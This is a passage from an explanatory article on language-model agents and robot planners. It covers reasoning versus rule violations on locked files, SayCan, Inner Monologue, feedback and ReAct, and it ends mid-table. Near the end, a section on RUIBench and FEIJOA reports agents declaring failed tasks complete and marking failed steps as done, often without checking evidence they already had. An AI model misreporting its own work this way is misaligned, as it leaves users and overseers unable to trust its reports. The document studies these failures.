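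Mouseli and Moayedi ran the same models with reasoning switched on and off, and varied how much of the agent's earlier writing stayed in its context. They counted a violation whenever the agent tried to move or delete a locked file in /logs. The table gives violations as a share of all attempts to move or delete a file in that folder. Checking files more often did not generally make up for the missing reasoning. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B checked a file about three times per episode, versus about 1.6 times with reasoning, and still broke the rule far more often.

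| Agent | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasons, keeps only its past commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasons, also keeps its short replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Reasons, keeps replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

The agents that reasoned avoided violations without doing less. Qwen3-8B archived more files with reasoning than without, and the share of its episodes that fully succeeded rose from 44% to about 75%. For Qwen3.5-9B, that share rose from 35% to between 53% and 65%.

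Both models are small and come from the same developer, and the task is artificial. Mouseli and Moayedi also tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Reasoning reduced violations at every size, but by only 11.5 percentage points for the largest model, compared with 20.5 points in the same comparison for the 8-billion-parameter model. The effect may be smaller still in the much larger models that many agents use. The comparison also does not control for the amount of computation, since Qwen3-8B wrote thousands of characters of reasoning per turn.

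### Why old notes do not replace new reasoning

Reasoning could help an agent by letting it think before it acts or by leaving notes for later turns. In the eight-turn runs, most of the benefit came from thinking before acting. Reasoning at each turn lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points even when the system deleted the reasoning after every turn. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by a further 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. In the sixteen-turn runs, which had seven toggles instead of three, keeping all the reasoning made a clearer difference of 2.8 points. Notes may matter more for agents whose context no longer contains the full history.

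Notes also helped when the agent did not reason at the current turn. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions from agents that had been reasoning and had the model choose the next command directly. Qwen3-8B made 5.25 violations per 100 decisions when the context held only past commands and observations, and 1.5 when it also included the model's earlier replies. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 9.75 to 1. Part of the drop came from the agents moving fewer files. With all its earlier reasoning in the context but no new reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B made 24 correct moves of log files, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without notes.

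A note can also become wrong. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi selected histories in which the agent's latest note about a file was correct, such as "beta.log is unlocked". They compared the agent's next command with and without a new announcement that the file's lock had been toggled. The toggle locked the file in 75 histories and unlocked it in another 75. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B moved the file when its notes were in the context.

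| Qwen3-8B with notes | Toggle locks the file: moves without it | Moves with it | Toggle unlocks the file: moves without it | Moves with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No current reasoning | 36 | 31 | 3 | 9 |
| Current reasoning | 52 | 21 | 0 | 19 |

An agent that follows the toggle should move the file less often after it becomes locked and more often after it becomes unlocked. Without current reasoning, these two changes add up to $(36-31)+(9-3)=11$ out of 150 decisions, or 0.07. With current reasoning, they add up to $31+19=50$, or 0.33. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same measure was 0.11 without current reasoning and 0.31 with it.

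The outdated notes did Qwen3-8B more harm than having no notes. When the toggle had just locked the file, Qwen3-8B without current reasoning moved it in 31 of 75 cases with the notes and in 10 without them. Qwen3.5-9B did not show this effect, moving the file 17 times with the notes and 20 times without. Mouseli and Moayedi added most of the new announcements to existing histories themselves, so these counts do not measure how often notes mislead an agent in ordinary runs.

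Even with current reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file 21 times. In all 21 cases, the job had already toggled the same file before. In 11 of them, the model wrote that the file had been toggled again but still concluded that it was unlocked. In the other 10, its reasoning did not clearly separate the two events. Mouseli and Moayedi then repeated the test and labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4", which reduced these errors from 26 to 13. The labels did not clearly help the agent when it acted without reasoning. So a model can lose track of a state even when it writes out its reasoning, and clearer observations can make that less likely.

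### Other text in place of the model's reasoning

If the benefit comes from working out the situation, text that does not work it out should not help. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and inserted different text before the next command. One version contained as many dots as the model's own reasoning had tokens. Another contained reasoning the model had written in a different episode. A third contained an accurate table of every file's lock and location.

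| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Rate | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 / 43 | 49% | 21 / 52 | 40% |
| Dots | 27 / 58 | 47% | 21 / 53 | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 / 28 | 82% | 10 / 25 | 40% |
| Accurate table | 32 / 101 | 32% | 20 / 128 | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 | 6% | 2 / 46 | 4% |

The rates without reasoning are higher than in the full runs, but the two are not directly comparable. The saved prompts start at the third turn and come from agents that had been reasoning, and here the model always chose its most probable command.

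The dots gave the model more tokens to process but no intermediate results to read back, so their failure fits the theory. An older experiment that Li and colleagues mention also fits it: a model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered directly. The dots' failure would also fit any other explanation in which the content of the reasoning matters.

The table is the more revealing control because it gave the agent the exact information it would otherwise have had to infer. Violations became less common per attempt but remained several times more common than with the model's own reasoning. With the table, Qwen3-8B also issued more move commands (148, up from 79) and made fewer checks (18, down from 155), so the total number of violations did not fall. The model often moved a file that the table listed as locked.

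In a further test, Mouseli and Moayedi swapped the reasoning between two histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked. The lock did not change during the episode. Across 114 such pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used the reasoning it had written for the locked version. When it was given its reasoning for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, although its context still listed the file as locked. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly, moving the file in 41 of 104 pairs. When the reasoning stayed the same and only the history was swapped, the agent's decision about moving the file changed in at most two pairs.

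They repeated the swap with files that had been toggled once, so the agent had to infer the current state. The results for Qwen3-8B on 122 pairs follow.

| Reasoning | Moves when the file is now locked | Moves when the file is now unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 |
| Written for this history | 4 | 37 |
| Written for the other history | 39 | 4 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's actions fit the old state better than the new one. Its own reasoning corrected this, and the swapped reasoning reversed the correction. Reasoning only partly helped Qwen3.5-9B. In 303 pairs, it reduced the model's moves of locked files from 98 to 7 but did not increase its moves of unlocked files (13 without reasoning and 12 with it).

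The agent seems to act on the plan in its reasoning more than on the individual facts in it. Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the explicit statements about a file's lock, for example by changing "locked" to "unlocked". This changed whether the agent moved the file in just one pair. In one edited example, the reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still included the instruction not to touch it, and the agent didn't move the file.

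### Whether the limit on layers explains the errors

The theorem about rearranging drawers does not cover the locks. To find the current state of a file, an agent needs the last state that it knows for certain and the number of toggles $k$ since then. If 1 stands for locked and 0 for unlocked, then

$$s_{\text{now}} = (s_{\text{last}} + k) \bmod 2.$$

In the episode above, beta.log started at 1 and had two toggles, which gives $(1+2) \bmod 2 = 1$, so it was locked again. The result depends only on the starting state and whether $k$ is even or odd. The order of the toggles makes no difference, so a network can count them in parallel. One layer could find the last known state, another could count the toggles after it, and a third could reverse the state if the count is odd.

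Parity lies in TC⁰, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute it if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Li and colleagues proved, without relying on an unproven assumption, that such a transformer cannot compute parity on inputs of every length if it uses a fixed number of bits per number, which is closer to how real models run. But it can still handle any short sequence, for example by storing the answer for each possible count. The agents had to track three toggles in the main runs and seven in the long ones, and the theory does not rule out doing this in 36 layers.

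Qwen3-8B nevertheless failed at the simplest case. Mouseli and Moayedi asked it directly whether a file was locked and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They measured how often the model rated "locked" as more likely for a locked file than for an unlocked one, where chance would give 0.5. Without reasoning, the model scored 0.99 if the file had not been toggled since its value was last stated. After an odd number of toggles, usually just one, it scored 0.28, which means it tended to give the old value. Reasoning raised this to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 after an odd number of toggles, with or without reasoning.

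The more likely explanation is that the models had not been trained to do this calculation in a single step, even though their architecture allows it. Repeating the last stated value is right for most facts in most texts, and a model that has learned to do this needs something to override the habit. Writing out the sequence of events turns one unfamiliar calculation into several familiar ones. If this explanation is correct, training on many episodes with toggles could teach a model to track locks without written reasoning. But if the assumption about TC⁰ holds, no amount of training could teach a model to solve the drawer problem without written reasoning for long enough sequences. Mouseli and Moayedi did not train any models, so their experiment does not test this explanation.

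In most of the violations in the ordinary runs, the agent needed no such calculation to know that the file was locked. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked log file 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the file's last stated value was "locked" and it had not been toggled since. One reason is that the agent often checked files after a toggle, as it did in the episode above, so the correct state was already written in its context when it broke the rule.

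For these errors, reasoning seems to have helped the agent apply the rule to a fact it already had. This would also explain why the accurate table was not enough. No agent in the main runs broke the rule before the first toggle. After that, violations occurred even on files that had kept their original state. Without reasoning, 12.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts on such files were violations, compared with at most 0.4% with reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that the announcements may interfere with the use of facts that have not changed, but did not test this.

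## Plans carried out without checking the result

Some of the first language-model planners wrote a whole plan in advance for a robot or simulator to carry out. Unlike the agents in the locked-file experiment, which got a reply to every command, these planners got no feedback. Engineers call this open-loop planning, in contrast to closed-loop planning, which uses the result of each step to choose the next.

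An open-loop plan may contain steps the agent cannot carry out in its surroundings, such as vacuuming in a room without a vacuum cleaner. It also assumes that every step succeeds, so a robot that fails to grasp an object may still drive to the table and try to put it down.

### Household plans that sound right

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, January 2022) tested how much knowledge of everyday chores language models already contained. The researchers gave a model one chore with its steps and the name of another, such as "Get glass of milk", and had it write a plan for the second. Most of the models had no training for this, and none received any information about the home. The test covered 88 chores in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions.

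A plan counted as executable if the simulator could interpret every step and the conditions for each step held. For example, the agent must open the fridge before it can grab the milk. Ten people also judged whether the steps would complete the chore.

| Author of the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 8% | 78% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 18% | 65% |
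| GPT-3, steps translated into allowed actions | 73% | 66% |
| Codex, steps translated into allowed actions | 79% | 55% |
| Smaller GPT-3, trained on other household plans | 66% | 65% |
| People | 100% | 70% |

GPT-3's plans scored higher for correctness than the human ones, but the comparison favours GPT-3 because it could write anything, while people had to build their plans from the simulator's fixed list of actions. This freedom also meant that GPT-3's plans rarely ran. A phrase like "microwave the chocolate milk" makes sense to a reader but matches no action or object in the simulator. Executability scores can also mislead, since the small model GPT-2 reached 39% mostly by repeating the example plan for a different chore.

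To make the plans executable, Huang and colleagues listed all 47,522 steps that the simulator allows. They used a second language model to turn each phrase into a vector, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. For a phrase $\hat{a}$ from the planner and an allowed step $a$, the score is

$$C(f(\hat{a}), f(a)) + \beta P(\hat{a}).$$

Here $f$ produces the vectors, $C$ measures how similar they are, and $P$ is the average log-probability the planner assigns to the words of its phrase. The weight $\beta$ was 0.3. The system adds the allowed step with the highest score to the plan before the planner writes the next one, so later steps build on something the agent can do. Without this step-by-step correction, 40% of GPT-3's plans ran, compared with 73% with it.

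Translation lowered correctness by 12 percentage points for GPT-3 and 10 for Codex. In one of GPT-3's plans for brushing teeth, the agent originally puts toothpaste on the toothbrush and brushes, but after translation it finds the toothbrush, turns to it, points at it and washes it. The translation model handled compound instructions badly, and some plans ended too soon, such as one for washing the dishes that stops after the agent picks up a plate. The simulator also contributed to the errors because it lacks some of the actions that the chores need.

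These repairs address only part of the first weakness. The translated planner has a list of available actions, but no information about what is in the room or whether a step worked. The experiment also assumed that a robot could reliably carry out a step such as "grab cup", which real robots often fail to do.

### How SayCan chooses a skill

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, April 2022) presented SayCan, a planning system for a real robot in an office kitchen. The robot already had skills such as finding an object, picking it up and putting it down. SayCan had the language model rate the name of each available skill as the next line of the plan, rather than write freely, and combined this rating with an estimate of whether the skill would work at that moment.

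For an instruction $i$ and a skill with the name $\ell_\pi$, the score at step $n$ is

$$p(\ell_\pi \mid i, \ell_{\pi_0}, \ldots, \ell_{\pi_{n-1}}) \cdot p(c_\pi \mid s_n, \ell_\pi).$$

The first factor is the language model's probability for the skill's name, given the instruction and the skills chosen so far. The second is the estimated chance that the skill succeeds ($c_\pi$) from the current state $s_n$. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, SayCan adds the skill's name to the plan, and the process repeats until "done" scores highest. Ahn and colleagues multiply the factors on the assumption that a failed skill makes no progress, while a successful one makes progress with the probability the language model gives it.

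For picking up objects, the estimates came from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward reflects the chance of success. Ahn and colleagues rescaled each raw value $v$ to $(v - 0.2)/0.3$ and clipped the result to between 0 and 1. Driving somewhere gets an estimate based on distance, and "done" always gets 0.1. Putting an object down always gets 1, because they relied on the language model to place this step after picking something up.

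Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks for help. The example below uses SayCan's rules, with invented numbers for the language model's probabilities and the raw values.

| Situation | Skill | Language model | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sponge in view | Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| | Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | **0.27** |
| | Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
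| Sponge in front of the robot | Pick up the sponge | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.64** |
| | Bring it to the user | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| | Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| After a failed grasp | Pick up the sponge | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| | Bring it to the user | 0.85 | 0.90 | **0.765** |
| | Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

At first, the language model's top choice is to pick up the sponge straight away. With no sponge in view, the raw value for picking one up is 0.2 or less, so the estimate is 0 and the robot looks for a sponge instead. When it reaches one, the raw value rises to 0.44 and the estimate to 0.8.

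The grasp then fails, but the plan now contains the line "pick up the sponge", so the language model moves on to the delivery. The camera still shows the sponge on the counter, and the estimate for another attempt is still high, but even an estimate of 1 would give a second attempt a score of only 0.05, too low to change the decision. The robot drives off with an empty gripper, and when it arrives, the system treats putting the sponge down as certain to succeed.

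SayCan checks the current state before every skill, so it is not fully open loop. But this check affects only the success estimates, and the language model receives no signal that a step failed. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot easily react when a skill fails despite a high estimate.

### SayCan's results on 101 instructions

The robot, which used PaLM-540B as its language model, received 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Three people judged each plan and each attempt, and each counted as a success if at least two of them voted for it.

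| Type of instruction | Number | Planned correctly | Planned correctly without success estimates | Executed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 15 | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Indirectly named objects ("a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 53% | 47% |
| Indirectly named actions ("restock") | 15 | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 93% | 87% |
| Different starting situations | 11 | 64% | 18% | 55% |
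| Requests in people's own words | 15 | 87% | 67% | 87% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 67% | 47% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |

The success estimates helped most when the robot started partway through a task, for instance with the can it had to deliver already in its gripper. This is expected, since the language model had no other information about the starting situation. On long tasks, the estimates added only one correct plan out of 15.

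Another version let the language model write its plan freely, then matched each step to the most similar skill, much as Huang and colleagues had done. It planned 74% of the instructions correctly, compared with 84% for SayCan.

Correct plans often failed in practice. On the long tasks, the robot had a correct plan for 11 of the 15 instructions but completed only 7. In a real kitchen, it planned 81% of all instructions correctly and completed 60%. The gap was widest in a separate test with drawers, where the plans were right for all 21 requests but only 33% of the attempts succeeded. In most of the failures, the robot had not opened the drawer wide enough to put anything in, or had not closed it fully.

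Ahn and colleagues also gave the raw instructions to a policy that had learned the robot's skills through behaviour cloning, and it completed none of the 101. When they first replaced each instruction with the most similar known command or series of commands, the policy completed 60% of the single-skill instructions and none of the others. Its failure shows that something has to break a request into short commands such as "pick up the can", which the policy had learned from. But it is little evidence of how well a policy could do after training on longer requests.

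The language model caused 65% of SayCan's errors, and the success estimates caused the other 35%. Most failures on long tasks came from stopping early, for example after bringing one of two objects. Because "done" has a fixed value of 0.1, it can beat a useful skill with an estimate of 0.9 only if the language model gives it more than nine times the probability. When the robot stopped early, either the model gave "done" a much higher probability than the remaining skills, or those skills had low success estimates.

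The examples in the prompt strongly affected whether the model stopped. In a text-only simulation, the model produced correct plans for 52% of the instructions when the prompt had no examples, but only 10% if the plan also had to end with "done". With all 17 examples, the figure was 88% by either measure.

SayCan also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple, so Ahn and colleagues tried a version in which the language model first writes an explanation of what the user wants. SayCan then adds the explanation to the prompt and scores the skills as before. In one example, a user asks for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine. The model writes that it will bring the lime soda, and the plan that follows is to bring it.

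This was an early case of a robot planner writing an explanation before acting, but the paper gives little evidence that the explanation helped. It presents three successful examples and no success rate. The new prompt also differs from the standard one by listing the objects in the kitchen and including a solved request for something that isn't a fruit. The explanation may have helped, but so may these additions. The model also writes the explanation before the first skill, so the explanation cannot account for a skill that fails later.

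### Feedback in words

Many of the same researchers tackled the second weakness in July 2022. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, added descriptions of what had happened to the language model's prompt while the robot worked. They used three main kinds of feedback:

- A success detector reports whether the last skill worked, for instance as "success: no".
- A scene description lists the visible objects or the parts of the goal that the robot has reached.
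- A person answers questions that the language model asks, such as which drink they would like.

The language model needed only examples in its prompt, without further training. Yao and colleagues later built an imitation of this system to compare with ReAct.

The first trials used a simulated tabletop with coloured blocks and bowls. Huang, Xia and colleagues added random errors to the camera images, the choice of where to grasp and the placement of objects, and ran each task 50 times. They compared the language-model planners with CLIPort, a policy that chooses each movement directly from an image and the instruction. They had trained CLIPort on 20,000 demonstrations of the first four tasks listed in the table.

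| Task | CLIPort | Planner with a list of objects | Also told whether each step worked | Told which goals it has reached, and writes thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 24% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Stack all blocks | 2% | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| All blocks to one side or corner | 2% | 30% | 28% | 30% |
| All blocks in one bowl | 32% | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| Blocks in different corners (new) | 0% | 20% | 20% | 26% |
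| Blocks in matching bowls (new) | 0% | 56% | 70% | 82% |
| Blocks in mismatched bowls (new) | 0% | 62% | 76% | 86% |
| Stack on one side or corner (new) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 6% |

CLIPort failed every attempt at the four new tasks because it had not learned what the new instructions required, whereas the language model could often break those instructions down into simple movements. Lack of feedback was not the problem, since CLIPort received a new image before each movement.

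On the four tasks from its training, CLIPort mainly had trouble stopping. Its average success rate rose from 15% to 58% when the simulator signaled that the task was complete. The best language-model planner averaged about 52% on the same tasks without that signal.

Feedback on whether each step had worked improved results on five of the eight tasks, made no difference on one and slightly lowered results on two. However, this feedback covers only the latest movement. If the robot knocks over a half-built tower while placing another block, the planner also needs feedback that an earlier step has been undone.

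The version in the last column can receive this information. The language model first lists the goals, such as which block belongs in which bowl. After every movement, the simulator reports which goals are met, and the model writes down what is left to do. On all eight tasks, this version did better than the one with success messages. It had both better feedback and written reasoning, so the results do not show how much each one helped. The simulator also checked only the goals that the model had listed, so its reports could not reveal whether the model had misunderstood the instruction.

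A real robot arm then did two tasks ten times each, again with random errors added to its movements. In one, it had to finish a stack of three blocks, but the bottom block was at first hidden under another. In the other, it had to sort fruit and bottles onto separate plates.

| Feedback | Finish the stack | Sort the objects |
|---|---|---|
| List of objects at the start only | 20% | 20% |
| Updated list of objects | 40% | 50% |
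| Success messages | 40% | 40% |
| Both | 100% | 80% |

An updated list reveals objects that were hidden at the start, while success messages lead the planner to retry failed movements. Neither kind of feedback solves both problems, and many runs needed both, which explains why the combination did so much better than either one alone.

### The kitchen trials with deliberate disturbances

The most direct comparison with SayCan used the same kind of robot and kitchen. In some trials, people made a skill fail by interfering while the robot carried it out. Sometimes the robot only had to try again, and sometimes it needed a different skill. A trained model provided the success messages by comparing images from before and after each skill, and a person listed the visible objects.

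| Tasks | SayCan | With success messages | With success messages and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Fetching and throwing away | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Using drawers | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Picking up objects, disturbed | 13% | 25% | 33% |
| Fetching and throwing away, disturbed | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Using drawers, disturbed | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| All trials | 31% | 49% | 60% |

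SayCan almost always failed after a disturbance, much like the robot in the sponge example. This comparison shows that feedback enables recovery, but not how often a robot needs it, because the disturbances were designed to make skills fail. Feedback also helped in the undisturbed trials, which are a better guide to ordinary use. The paper reports 120 trials across these conditions, so some of the percentages may be based on fewer than ten trials.

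The language model's prompt contained solved tasks that showed it how to respond to the messages. In these examples, the robot repeats a failed grasp or takes a grapefruit soda because there is no water. The model sometimes went beyond the examples. When a person told it that a purple block was too heavy, it proposed looking for a lighter one. Huang, Xia and colleagues note that such behaviour was inconsistent. In some cases, the model ignored the feedback and tried to use objects that weren't there.

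### What feedback repairs and what it leaves open

Feedback is most useful when failures are random. Suppose a task requires four grasps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A robot that never checks its grasps has a probability of $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$ of completing all four. If it detects every failure and can try each grasp up to three times, the probability rises to $1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$ for each grasp and about 0.90 for all four. Retrying helps even if the robot can't determine why a grasp failed.

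Retrying does not help if the cause of the failure is still present. The knife agent, for example, had to work out that it was in the wrong place before it could clean the knife.

Later experiments confirm that it helps to check results while acting. In *VLCP* (2026), a model writes the program that controls a simulated robot. The robot completed 35.1% of the tasks when the model rewrote the program every 50 steps, but almost none when the model wrote it only once. In a test from *PLanAR* (2026), a person takes a piece of fruit that the robot has just grasped and puts it back on the table. Both open-loop versions of the system, which didn't check results, carried on as if the robot still held the fruit. One of them had a formal plan that listed the effects of each step, but the list helped only when the system also checked for those effects.

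Replanning can be worthwhile even if nothing disturbs the robot, because the original plan may be wrong. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) found that replanning consistently helped planners reach their goals in unchanging scenes. But on a separate measure of whether the final plan was logically correct, the planner that replanned (closed-loop) did better in one of 12 scenarios, and the planner that didn't (open-loop) did better in three.

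Checking results depends on accurate feedback. A false report of failure causes unnecessary attempts, and a false report of success hides a problem. In *Guardian* (2025), a model trained specifically to detect failures raised a robot system's average success rate from 0.45 to 0.54. Without this training, the same model was so poor at telling success from failure that it made the robot worse at tasks it could otherwise do. Success detection has since become a standard ability of robot-planning models, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* lists it among the model's core capabilities.

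An agent can receive accurate information and still draw the wrong conclusion. Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *FEIJOA*, replayed 20 failed steps in which a mobile robot had tried to place an object or wipe a surface. The language-model agent marked the failed step as done and moved on in 9 cases when it received only a short status text, and in 6 when it received images from before and after the step. When it also received the verdict of a separate model, whose only job was to judge whether the step had worked, the number fell to 2. The test probably makes the separate model look more accurate than it is, because the researchers found the 20 failures by checking that model's reports of failure, which excluded any failures it had missed.

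Agents also have trouble judging whether the whole task is finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) gave ten models feedback on whether their actions had worked, but not on whether they had reached the goal. Nine of them ran into fewer blocked paths, but for six of the ten, better movement did not reliably lead to better judgement about when to stop. SayCan had the same problem on long tasks.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in recent agents that control simulated robot arms. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared 82% of its failed episodes complete, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra declared 71%. Reports on whether each grasp or placement had worked left the overall success rate at 73%. With automatic retries the rate was 67%, and only 2 of 32 retries rescued a failed grasp. These failures were probably not random enough for repetition to help.

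Checking after every action can also lower an agent's success rate. In one comparison, Claude Code succeeded in 58% of episodes when it chose one action at a time, 66% when it sent several at once without seeing the results in between, and 76% when it wrote short programs that could check the scene and adjust their next steps. The programs did worse on a real robot. On five tasks, their success rate fell from 90% in simulation to 36% on a physical arm, below the 42% for single actions. Grasps slipped and depth measurements were inaccurate, so it was more important to correct small errors along the way.

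In many of the false claims of success, the agent had already received images that showed the failure. Bai and colleagues had a model with a fresh context judge the result from the last images each agent had received. It detected the failure in 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model that had controlled the robot, and in 92% of these cases the agent had declared success without looking again.

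## Writing a thought before acting: the ReAct method

A planner that receives feedback still has to work out what the feedback means for its next step. In October 2022, Yao and colleagues proposed that the language model write this reasoning into its context before it acts. They called the method ReAct, for reasoning and acting. All scores below come from 2022 models and don't show how well current agents do on the same tasks.

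### How a thought enters the context

An action-only agent chooses from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of commands that the environment accepts. ReAct adds the set $\mathcal{L}$ of everything the model could write in ordinary language:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}.$$

If the agent chooses a command, the environment responds, and both the command and the observation join the context. If the agent writes a thought $\hat{a}_t$ instead, nothing changes in the environment and no observation comes back. The thought becomes the latest part of the context:

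$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t).$$

A thought doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can influence later actions only as text in the model's input. In the knife game, the ReAct agent picked up the knife and wrote that it next had to go to the sink and clean the knife. Choosing the command "go to sinkbasin 1" takes much less inference right after that sentence than after a list of objects on a countertop.

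In Yao's released code for the household game, a thought is any line that starts with "think:", and the program always returns "OK." in response.

Letting the agent choose any text makes good choices much harder to learn from scratch, because the possible sentences are endless and most are useless. ReAct therefore relies on a model that already writes sensible text. The prompt gives PaLM-540B solved examples that include thoughts written by a person: six for HotpotQA, three for FEVER, two for each type of household task and one for WebShop.

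The examples also determine how often the agent thinks. In the two encyclopedia tasks, every action follows a thought, and the released code enforces this by ending the prompt with the label for the next thought. A household game can take dozens of commands, most of which need no deliberation, so its examples contain thoughts only at important points. This leaves the timing of thoughts to the model. WebShop works the same way.

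### What the agent uses thoughts for

The examples that people wrote for the prompts show several uses.

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Split the goal into subgoals | Find a lettuce, clean it at the sink, then put it on the dining table |
| Recall where things are usually found | A lettuce is probably in the fridge or on the table, so start with the fridge |
| Track progress and choose the next subgoal | The agent has the lettuce and now needs the sink |
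| Pick out the relevant part of an observation | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains |
| Handle an exception | "High Plains" has two meanings, so search for the one in the United States |
| Compare or calculate | A magazine from 1844 is older than one from 1989 |

The High Plains lines come from a HotpotQA example about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The question asks for the elevation range of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into. The player searches for the orogeny, but the returned text does not mention an eastern sector. They look up that phrase, learn that the sector extends into the High Plains, and search for "High Plains", which returns only a note that the name refers to two different regions. A more specific search gives the answer, 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

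Before each action, a thought records what the last observation contributed and what is still missing. The action-only version of this example has the same five actions and observations but no thoughts, so a model that reads it has to infer why a search for "High Plains" follows a sentence about the eastern sector.

Thoughts can also change how an agent uses what it finds. After searching for "Reign Over Me", the ReAct agent wrote that the film was from 2007, not 2010, and rejected the FEVER claim that the action-only agent had accepted. Thoughts did not help with the false claim that Soyuz was part of the American space programme. The search for "Soyuz" returned a text about the word itself, and the action-only agent immediately answered that there was not enough information. The ReAct agent wrote that it should search for the American space programme, found no mention of Soyuz, and gave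 the same wrong answer.

### One shopping task with and without thoughts

The paper's appendix shows two attempts to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for less than 50 dollars, a failed one by the action-only agent and a successful one by ReAct. Both agents began with the same search and saw the same three products.

| Stage | Action-only agent | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|
| After the search | | Thought: none of the three products matches, but the third is worth checking |
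| Choice of product | First result, a hundred-pack of strawberry banana crisps for $85 | Third result, banana crisps for $12.99 |
| On the product page | | Thought: the product comes in apple cinnamon and in a pack of 6, and seems right |
| Choice of options | None | Apple cinnamon, pack of 16 |
| Reward | 0.125 | 1 |

The ReAct agent compared the products with the request before clicking on one, and it checked the options before buying. The action-only agent did neither, although it could have gone back to the search results.

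The thoughts are not very accurate, however. The agent rejected the first product because it was strawberry banana, but that product's page also offers a "fuji apple & cinnamon" flavour. The price and pack size would have been better reasons. The agent then objected that the third product was not apple cinnamon either, but chose it anyway. On the product page, it wrote "pack of 6" and then selected the pack of 16, which was correct.

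Both thoughts also closely follow the one solved example in the prompt, which is about buying a deodorant. That example has two thoughts at the same points, and its second thought also lists two options and concludes that the item "seems good to buy". The agent may have benefited as much from the habit of comparing products as from any particular conclusion it wrote down. Later experiments challenged the idea that the content of the thoughts causes the gain.

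### The scores with and without thoughts

The main comparison uses the same solved examples for both agents, with the thoughts deleted for the action-only one.

| Task | Action-only | ReAct | Reasoning without acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, best of six prompts | 45% | 71% | |
| WebShop, success rate | 30.1% | 40.0% | |
| FEVER, correct labels | 58.9% | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| HotpotQA, exact matches | 25.7% | 27.4% | 29.4% |

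Writing thoughts helped on all four tasks, but the gain was large only in the household game and the shopping task, where the agent has to take many actions and keep track of its goal.

On WebShop's 500 test instructions, adding thoughts raised the success rate by about ten percentage points, but the average score rose only from 62.3 to 66.6. This would happen if many purchases that had met most of the conditions now met all of them, for example because the agent remembered to select the right size. Yao and colleagues also report that the ReAct agent was better at identifying relevant products and options in the examples they checked. With one solved example, it succeeded more often than a model trained on 1,012 human demonstrations (29.1%) and one trained further with reinforcement learning on 10,587 instructions (28.7%). The action-only agent already matched those trained models, so only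 the ten-point gain is due to the thoughts.

To see how much the choice of examples matters, both agents were tested on the household game with six pairs of prompts that differed in the selection or order of solved example games. ReAct solved 57% of the games on average and 48% with its worst prompt, still more than the action-only agent solved with its best. Across the six pairs, adding thoughts increased the number of games solved by 33% to 90%, with an average increase of 62%. The paper does not report the action-only agent's average, but these figures imply that it was roughly 35%.

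The method also worked with GPT-3, which solved 78.4% of the household games. In Yao's released results, PaLM scored higher than GPT-3 on two of the other tasks, with 40% against 35.8% on WebShop and 62.2% against 54% on FEVER. GPT-3 has no action-only scores to compare against, so how much the thoughts contributed to its results is unknown.

### How large the gain in the household game is

The paper's most striking result, the 26-point gap between 45% and 71%, does not fit the scores for the separate task types. The action-only agent scores between 41% and 88% on these, so an overall score of 45% looks far too low. Shridhar and colleagues list how many of the 134 test games belong to each type, so the percentages can be converted back into numbers of solved games.

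| Task type | Games | Action-only | ReAct | Difference in games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
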